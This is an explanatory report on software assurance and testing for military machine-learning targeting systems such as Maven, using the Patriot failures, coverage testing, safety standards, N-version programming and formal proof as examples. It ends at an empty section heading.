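# Software assurance and testing of military machine-learning systems

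## What verification, validation and testing mean for a military system

Software assurance means establishing how far people can rely on a piece of software and recording the reasons so that others can examine them. Armed forces now have to do this for programs that help choose what to attack. These programs search images and other sensor data for possible targets, then classify and rank them. Many use machine learning, which means they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

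The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a US Department of Defense official who said it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that rate of about 340 targets a day, a 1% error rate would have meant three or four mistaken strikes daily.

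### Two questions

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Verifying a system means comparing it with its written specification, while validating it means comparing both the system and the specification with what users need in real conditions. Both rely on testing to produce data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and on evaluation to judge that data against stated criteria.

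A system can pass verification and fail validation, because a specification is only an estimate of what is needed. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were based on the many models available worldwide and were therefore very broad. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended to land without replying to the signal. The computer applied its criteria as written, so there was little wrong in terms of verification. But the battery needed a way to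 tell Iraqi missiles from everything else in the sky, and the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq.

The board listed seven other contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found the same mismatch between the operating protocol and actual conditions. Its task force, quoted in MIT Technology Review, described the protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi forces, so the protocol was built for a threat that did not exist.

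### When nobody writes the rules

The British board could find the fault in the Patriot's criteria because people had written them down, whereas a target recogniser built with machine learning has no written criteria to inspect.

Developers of an image-recognition model start with a large collection of images that people have labeled, for example as "tank" or "truck". The model, usually a neural network, is a long series of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the model's answers. A training program feeds in images, compares the answers with the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the answers less wrong. It repeats this many times. Developers don't write code that describes what a tank looks like. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of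 Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation.

In symbols, the model is a function f(x; θ), where x is an image and θ stands for all the parameters. Given n images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, training is a search for values of θ that make the average penalty

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

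as small as possible, where ℓ is a rule that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. People choose the images, the labels and ℓ. They do not choose θ.

The training data and the penalty for errors therefore act, in effect, as the specification, and like a written specification, they can fail to capture what users need. The Department of Defense gives the example of a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection in an attack, training penalizes missed attacks heavily, and the model raises the alarm on slight evidence. False alarms may then become so frequent that troops cannot use the device, even though it meets its specification.

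The department therefore applies Boehm's distinction to the data as well as to the finished model. To verify the data, a reviewer checks, among other things, that the labels are correct, that there are enough examples and that no one has tampered with them. To validate the data, the reviewer checks that they cover the intended mission. Ten thousand correctly labelled pictures of tanks in the desert would pass verification but fail validation if the war were in a snowy forest. Machine-learning engineers call the data they hold back to guide training a "validation set", but a good score on it belongs mostly to verification, because it shows that the model has learned its task without showing whether the task was the right one.

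Learned models also fail less predictably than most machines. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range, and engineers can use physics to anticipate the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. The department notes that for most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur, and performance can be unacceptable anywhere among the possible inputs, not only at the edges. A model that succeeds on two similar images may therefore still fail on a third that lies between them.

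### One target, from sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone video, because the military had far more of it than its analysts could watch. According to Lawfare, the deputy secretary of defense was won over by a demonstration in which a startup, for $120,000, trained a model on unclassified footage to show a white dot whenever a certain object came into view. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir then became its main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "Maven" for the whole programme, which includes models for automatic target recognition. The Maven Smart System is the software platform on which users see the output of those models beside other intelligence and act on it. Newsmax's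 *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that in March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the platform to become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of that September.

An early exercise shows the basic steps of the process. In the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite images at an Army base in North Carolina and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps reviewed the proposal and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The present system has more steps, and so more places where errors can occur.

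Anything the platform identifies must first appear in sensor data. US Central Command's version, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and these can include satellites, drones and radar. An image may be old, blurred or tied to the wrong coordinates, and no later step can recover what the sensor did not record.

The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The models were trained on millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A model can box a water truck or miss a real tank, and testers can only learn how often it makes each mistake by measuring. The first mistake is easier to catch, because an analyst looks at what is in the box but may never look at the ground where no box appeared.

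The platform then places the detection on a map with other intelligence, including friendly forces and no-strike zones outlined in blue. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before Maven, analysts spent 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. Combining the data automatically removes that work, but it also removes some chances for a person to notice that two records disagree. A record may describe what a building used to be, which is the kind of fault at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Because users share one synchronised picture, a wrong entry reaches all of them at once.

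Soldiers must also filter the candidates down to lawful targets, prioritize them and assign them to firing units. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes these steps, based on a study of the 18th Airborne Corps. The software helps by proposing weapons for a given strike and ranking them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to arrive. Every figure in a ranking can be correct even when the object to be struck has been misidentified. The ranking can also mislead because a place near the top looks like evidence about the target, when it may reflect only which aircraft is nearby.

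A person then approves or rejects the strike. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, Newsmax reports. But that responsibility does not ensure that people can check the software's output well. People tend to accept a usually reliable machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, and haste makes it worse. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Army leaders hoped for a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions and made each one alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, little more than the Patriot crew had.

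Finally, the order goes to a weapon. The tank may have moved since the image was taken, or a bus may have pulled up beside it. Analysts later assess the damage from imagery and other surveillance, and the system stores the result. The imagery can show that the weapon destroyed the object in the box, but it may not show if that object was never a tank. An analyst who starts from the original label can then easily copy the error into the record.

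### The order of the checks

Most weapons go through a sequence of checks that the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the US Air Force. Developers first test their own work, which for a learned model means scoring it on images they kept out of training. In developmental testing, which leans towards verification, engineers look for faults and check the system against its technical and contractual requirements. In operational testing, which leans towards validation, typical military users try to carry out a mission with the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. If it passes, officials approve it for use, and its users and makers then monitor its performance. How far a pass can be trusted depends partly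 on which offices do this work and how independent they are.

The Academies' committee judged that this sequence had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fails for AI. A learned model needs retraining as conditions change, and each retraining produces a model somewhat different from the one that passed testing. The committee also considered it certain that models in use will meet conditions absent from their training data. Programmes therefore have to monitor fielded models for drops in performance, collect the new cases, retrain, and test again on both old and new conditions. Older programmes could mostly finish such work before fielding.

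The committee cited Maven as a capability that the Air Force added to a major system already in the field, outside the normal acquisition process. In the Army, the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform in 90-day cycles tied to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which doubled as operational tests and ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence that close contact between users and engineers gets faults repaired quickly, but weaker evidence that they find the faults. Soldiers can report only what they notice, and errors are easier to notice on a practice range, where the organisers know what is on the ground, than in a war.

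### Who checks the check?

Engineers in safety-critical industries often gather their results into an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. The claim might be that a recogniser finds tanks in daytime drone video over open desert well enough to direct an analyst's attention. The evidence might be results from an exercise and a score on an independent test set, made up of images the developers never had. The argument gives the reasons why the score supports the claim, for instance that the test images resemble the desert in question and are correctly labelled. Writing out the case is useful mainly because it makes the argument explicit, and the argument is usually where assumptions have been left unstated.

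Every source of evidence about a system can be wrong. Test images can be mislabelled, a simulator can omit dust, a reviewer can be tired, and an office can answer to the people whose programme it is judging. Checking one source requires another, which can also be wrong. For example, according to the Department of Defense, engineers have built several tools that automatically search for situations in which an AI system fails, but all of them assume that an accredited simulated test environment is available. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulator is good enough for a stated use. It ought to rest on verification and validation of the simulator, which require real-world data that someone has collected and labelled correctly.

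The regress has no logical end. In practice it stops when a person with authority decides that the evidence will do, and nothing about that is improper, since every bridge and airliner rests on such a decision. The instruments do not have to be perfect either. What matters a great deal is whether they go wrong together. The chance that a false detection gets past a human reviewer is

P(software errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the software erred).

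As a hypothetical example, if the software makes an error once in 20 cases and the reviewer misses one error in 10, a mistake gets through once in 200 cases. If the reviewer has learned to trust the software and approves everything, a mistake gets through once in 20 cases, the same rate as with no review. The Patriot battery had a human crew, but their training had taught them to trust the computer.

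## How programming errors become weapon behaviour, and how they are caught

Twelve years before a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another one failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. The battery was guarding an air base in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War. The missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

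### A third of a second at Dhahran

A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. Once the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer calculates a small region, the range gate, where a Scud would appear next, and discards echoes from anywhere else. An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is a Scud. The computer calculates the gate's position from the object's velocity and the time since the last detection, so the position depends on the computer's clock.

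The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where 1/10 has an endless expansion (0.000110011001100…), much as 1/3 does in decimal. The Patriot's registers had room for only 24 bits. Cutting the expansion short made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095, according to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

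3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

A Scud flying at 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists the gate's shift as 687 metres, which implies a faster missile, but either distance was much too far for the system to track a Scud. Army officials said tracking failed once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours, when the table shows a shift of 137 metres.

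This account has a gap, which the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the same small error affects both readings, it should almost vanish when the computer subtracts one from the other. Write t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the pulses and ε for the relative error, which is 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. With the old conversion for both readings, the computer gets

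t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε)

which is wrong by a millionth of the interval. But the Army had modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one modification was a more accurate way to convert the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract an old-style reading from a new-style one:

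t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The extra term, εt₁, grows for as long as the computer stays on, reaching the 0.343 seconds calculated above after 100 hours. In this respect the original program was safer than the partly improved one, because it was wrong by the same proportion everywhere.

The error went unnoticed because the Patriot's designers expected the system to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to stay in one place for only a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. After one hour of running, the gate is off by 7 metres, which no ordinary test would show. In the Gulf, the batteries sat in fixed positions and ran for days. The endurance test that GAO mentions came after the attack.

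The Army also had little data on how the Patriot performed in the field. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Because the shift grows steadily, GAO calculated that it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, and they assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

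Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it had arrived in Saudi Arabia two days earlier. Crews still had to shut a battery down for an hour or two to install an update. A correct clock would have given the battery only a chance of hitting the Scud, because, as Skeel noted, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

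### Tracing, reading and running the code

The missed conversions were a plain coding error, and the assumption about running time kept testers from exposing it. Engineers have defences against both. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, makes several of them compulsory for US military software. (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

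Engineers start by tracing requirements. They number each one, then record which part of the code implements it and which test checks it. This exposes requirements that have no test and code that serves no requirement. The instruction calls for requirements that are measurable, testable and traceable to mission-critical functions. For the Patriot, a requirement to track a target at five times the speed of sound after N hours of continuous running would have forced someone to choose a value for N and testers to run the system for that long. Such requirements were often missing at the time. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that ill-defined requirements were a recurring problem, and that testers sometimes relied on inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together.

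In a code review, someone other than the author reads the program. A reviewer who listed every place where the Patriot software converted the time would have found the ones the programmers missed. But the reviewer would have needed to know that both readings must go through the same conversion, and programmers often don't write such rules down.

A recent test suggests that AI reviewers find more bugs when they have a written rule that the software should follow. The AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of such a rule. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found 11 of the bugs by reading the code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 without the rule, so supplying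 the rule to the older model helped more than upgrading to the newer one. Mythos 5.2 may have remembered some of the bugs it found, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs when asked about them. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. The program follows the possible paths through the code and looks for known kinds of mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes two bugs that show the limits of this method. Both were in missile-defence programs that students wrote for the experiment in the 1980s. One student forgot to set a function's result on one path, so the function returned whatever happened to be in memory. The compilers of the day did not check for this, but a static analyser can. Another student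 wrote y[i] where the geometry required y[j], which caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. That line is legal code, and only a reader who knows what the program is for can tell that it is wrong.

Testers run the code as well as reading it, and coverage measures tell them how much of it their tests have exercised. Take a made-up weapon that may fire only if its safety catch is off (S) and either the radar computer (R) or the person operating it (P) has classed the target as hostile:

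fire = S and (R or P)

Statement coverage requires only that the tests run every line, which a single test does here. Decision coverage requires tests that produce both possible results, and two tests that differ only in the safety catch are enough. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had left out R and P. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) exposes that omission by requiring, for every condition, two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. Aviation authorities expect MC/DC for the most critical software on airliners. Tests 1 to 4 below achieve it for this rule.

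| Test | S: safety off | R: radar, hostile | P: person, hostile | S and (R or P) | (S and R) or P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | fire | fire |
| 2 | no | yes | no | hold | hold |
| 3 | yes | no | no | hold | hold |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | fire | fire |
| not run | no | no | yes | hold | **fire** |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate S, tests 1 and 3 isolate R, and tests 3 and 4 isolate P. These four tests replace the eight possible combinations, and for ten conditions as few as 11 tests can replace 1,024.

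The last column shows what happens if the programmer misplaces the brackets. The faulty program passes all four tests, which still satisfy MC/DC, but it would fire with the safety catch on whenever the operator declared a target hostile. A tester who happened to pick the last row instead of test 2 would have met the same criterion and caught the bug.

Full code coverage would not have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. A one-hour test could have run every line of the Patriot's software and exercised every condition in it while the range gate was only 7 metres out of place. Coverage is close to meaningless for a neural network. The program does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of anything would cover nearly all of the code.

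### How much checking a program gets

Applying every method to every program is impractical, so the US military has a rule for deciding how much checking each one needs. For hardware, safety engineers multiply the severity of an accident by its probability, which they estimate from past failures. For software, *MIL-STD-882E*, the Defense Department's standard for system safety, replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard, on the grounds that most programs are one of a kind and have no failure history. The standard dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended text of September 2023 as current.

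Each combination of severity and control gets an index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or shows information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
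| 3. Redundant | Needs someone to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything related to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

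An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic under the standard, so a program that selects targets belongs in the first column. Its row depends on the role the human reviewer is assumed to play. If the program fires on its own, its index is 1. If the reviewer counts as one of several independent safeguards, the index is 2 and the standard does not require code analysis. If the program only influences the reviewer, the index is 3. Relying on a human reviewer therefore means the software is checked less, which is reasonable as long as the review works. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the program has more control than its category implies and has received less scrutiny than it needs.

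If a programme leaves out the tasks required for index 1, the manager must record the risk as high and then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. Under-analysed software can therefore enter service, but only if a named official accepts the risk. Local rules may be stricter. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one test complex, raises to high the risks that the standard rates one step lower.

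### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Aircraft carry spare hydraulic lines in case one fails, but spare copies of a program all contain the same bugs. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different versions of a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Airbus put two different programs in the A310's slat and flap controls, which disconnect if the programs disagree for too long.

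Taking a majority vote among three versions of a program is appealing because the vote rarely fails if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. With independent failures, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a million, and the majority is right on all the others. But if one input in 10,000 is difficult enough to make all three fail, that adds 100 failures per million, and the vote fails over 30 times as often as calculated.

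Knight and Leveson designed their student experiment to find out which of these is closer to the truth. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to evaluate 15 conditions using up to 100 simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

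Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

The failures did not cluster by university, so shared teaching was not an obvious explanation. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be obscure. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes. Debugging may also remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the common ones.

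The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one who had worked most on real-time systems made several of the shared mistakes too. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They held that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but by less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

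Cost used to be the main objection to writing multiple versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification, now that language models write code cheaply. This removes the expense but not the problem of shared mistakes. It may even make that problem worse, because 20 programs from one model all come from the same training, while Knight and Leveson's students at least had different educations.

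### Proof

Formal verification covers all of a program's possible inputs, whereas testing covers only a sample. An engineer writes the specification and the effect of each instruction in mathematical language, then proves that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof.

Suppose the Patriot's specification required the calculated time between two pulses to be within a millisecond of the true time. A proof that the partly modified program met this requirement would have to show that εt₁ stays below 0.001 seconds for every clock reading. The inequality fails once the clock passes 1,049 seconds, or about 17 and a half minutes, and an engineer attempting the proof would discover this without running the computer.

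Real programs take far more work to prove correct. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 meet their specification. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and it keeps the other programs on a computer apart from one another. The proof took about 20 person-years.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put seL4 into military vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of them was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to confine the parts of its software they had not verified, so that an intruder in one could not get into the flight controls. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of hackers six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computer, and they failed to break out of it. Their failure is modest evidence of security, and seL4's proof matters more because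 it covers attacks that the team did not think of.

Verification on this scale was too expensive for most software until AI began to write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification firm Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make it crash. Claude turned these tests into specifications, then proved that no input up to a set size, including those the fuzz tests never tried, can cause a memory error.

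РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude proved such properties for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library, and that an independent tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. Some proofs failed because the code had bugs, which Claude fixed before trying again. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer would be very unlikely to find it. These results matter for military software because the department's instruction tells programmes to use existing code, including open-source code, before writing their own.

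The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors (RISC-V), in a modelled version of the Linux operating system. A fire-control computer that runs many tasks at once would need different proofs. Software without memory errors can also still fail in other ways. The Patriot's software failed at Dhahran without crashing, because it had run for 100 hours without interruption.

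A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be inadequate. Suppose the Patriot's engineers had specified a timing error of less than 20 milliseconds over four hours, based on how they expected crews to use the system. The faulty program meets that specification, since its error after four hours is about 14 milliseconds. The proof would have been sound, but the battery would still have missed the Scud. Writing a specification for image recognition is even harder because nobody can define mathematically what a tank looks like, which limits what engineers can prove about neural networks.

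A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves like an idealised processor, so the guarantee lapses if the real chip has a design flaw or if radiation flips a bit in its memory. The description used in the proof can also be wrong. A proof about the Patriot that treated clock readings as exact numbers instead of 24-bit ones would have missed the rounding error. Engineers who verify source code must also trust the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions. Claude's proofs don't rely on the compiler because they concern the compiled code.

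Finally, the tools that check proofs are programs and can have bugs themselves. In the summer of 2026, a fault in Lean, a widely used proof checker, briefly let through a false disproof of a famous mathematical conjecture, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Help Net Security reports that the flaws Anthropic's reviewers found that year included one in a Linux component that checks programs before they run inside the system's core. Such bugs are a much smaller worry than a bad specification, because the part of a proof checker that people must trust is usually small, many people use it, and an engineer can run the same proof through a second checker. Nobody has an equivalent tool for checking whether the specification is right.

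### Code written by AI

The same models that write proofs also write a growing share of ordinary code. The Department of War's instruction encourages programmes to use them, but classes their output as "unverified input", like data from an outside source. Developers remain fully accountable for this code and must give it the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. The rule also covers automated tests written by AI.

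This is a sensible default, but it relies heavily on reviewers. The US military's guidance at Code.mil warns that generative AI introduces new kinds of error and turns developers from creators into reviewers. A programmer who writes a function has at least thought about what it must do, but a reviewer who receives a thousand plausible lines may not know the rule that one of them breaks. Having the rule raised Claude's score from 11 bugs to 20. Automation bias adds to the problem. A machine-checked proof would help because the reviewer could concentrate on a short specification. The instruction's list of assurance evidence names code analysis, fuzzing, penetration testing and code review, but not formal proof, although its wording allows other kinds of evidence.

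The instruction does not cover early prototypes or research software until they move into acquisition or operational use. A tool that soldiers try in an exercise may therefore not have undergone these checks, and its users may already rely on it by the time it enters service.

The rules leave a further gap where AI writes both a program and its tests. If a model misreads the specification when writing the program, it may well make the same mistake in the tests, and the program will then pass. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes even among 27 people working independently. The instruction's section on AI does not require programmes to use separate models for the two jobs, but programmes must record the models they used to generate or test software, so an assessor can find out afterwards whether one model did both.

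## How faults in training data become faults in a targeting model

Once engineers had traced the Patriot's clock error, they could fix it by changing a few lines of code. Developers cannot do the same for a model that mistakes water trucks for missile launchers. Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that they cannot find and correct the point where a network went wrong. They have to change the data and retrain the model.

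The old programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" covers several data faults that arise in different ways and need different checks. Bad data often don't look bad, though the saying suggests they do.

### Ninety percent confident, 25 percent right

In late 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

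The sample was unrepresentative, even if every image in it was sharp and correctly labelled. Training reduces the average penalty on the images that developers have, but it does little to control the model's answers to images unlike them. A missile looks quite different from the side than from above, so parameters that detect it in one view may be useless for the other.

The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, though people usually attribute the drop to the viewing angle. Simpson's account doesn't show how much of the drop each change caused. Testers would have to vary them one at a time to find out.

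The model's confidence and its accuracy come from different places. A recogniser gives each class k a score zₖ, and software commonly turns the scores into percentages with the formula

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model gives an image scores of 4 for "missile", 1 for "truck" and 1 for "empty ground", the softmax formula converts them into 91% confidence in "missile". The formula only compares the scores with one another, so a picture of a cow that produced the same scores would also be classified as a missile with 91% confidence. Measuring the model's accuracy requires comparing its answers with what the images actually show.

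Engineers call a model calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A model can be calibrated for one sensor but not for another. If Simpson's figure was the average confidence, the recogniser's confidence was about 65 percentage points too high, and showing analysts only high-confidence detections would have removed few of its mistakes.

Makers of driverless cars deal with this problem by collecting more data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes fleets that record new cases continuously, and some systems select moments when the software and the driver disagree. Armed forces find this harder. They may have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures from other angles, and Russian and Chinese missiles are hard to photograph. Commercial tools for updating models also tend to be designed for a constant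 fast data connection, which forward units often lack in a war.

Too many examples of an object can also be a fault. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this "giraffing", after models that were trained on too many pictures with giraffes and too few without, and so detect giraffes where there are none. Military collections are probably prone to this, since people tend to save images that have something in them.

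An unbalanced sample also distorts a test. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester runs it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses the opposite mix and gets 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither figure predicts how well the classifier will do in use, and the same would be true of a classifier for tanks and trucks.

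### What labellers get wrong

In object detection, a label consists of a box and a class name. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) lists four ways a label can be wrong: the labeller misses an object, boxes something that isn't one, chooses the wrong class or puts the box in the wrong place.

Four kinds of labelling fault appear in xView, a large public collection of satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) shows examples of unlabelled cars, cars with boxes of the wrong size and "boat" labels where there is no boat. The labels are also inconsistent. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports that some ships lack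 the "Maritime Vessel" label and that only some full car parks are labelled "Vehicle Lot".

If a car in a training image has no label, training penalises the model for detecting it, which teaches the model to treat similar cars as background. Missing labels in test data also cause correct detections to be scored as false alarms.

Professional analysts also make labeling errors. For *COFGA* (2018), a collection of aerial photographs, two teams of imagery analysts boxed every vehicle they could detect and marked it as small or large. Experts who checked the work found that 4.3% of the boxes contained no vehicle, about 4.5% had the wrong size class, and the analysts had missed about 6.2% of the vehicles. A task with more classes or worse images would presumably produce more errors.

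Labellers can also be swayed by suggested labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. Showing people a proposed class raised the share who chose it by almost 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but made no such difference for one set of street scenes. A programme that saves time by having an old model propose labels may therefore pass some of that model's mistakes on to the new one. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each object and kept the split of their votes, which preserves any doubt about the object in the data.

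### When the answer key is wrong

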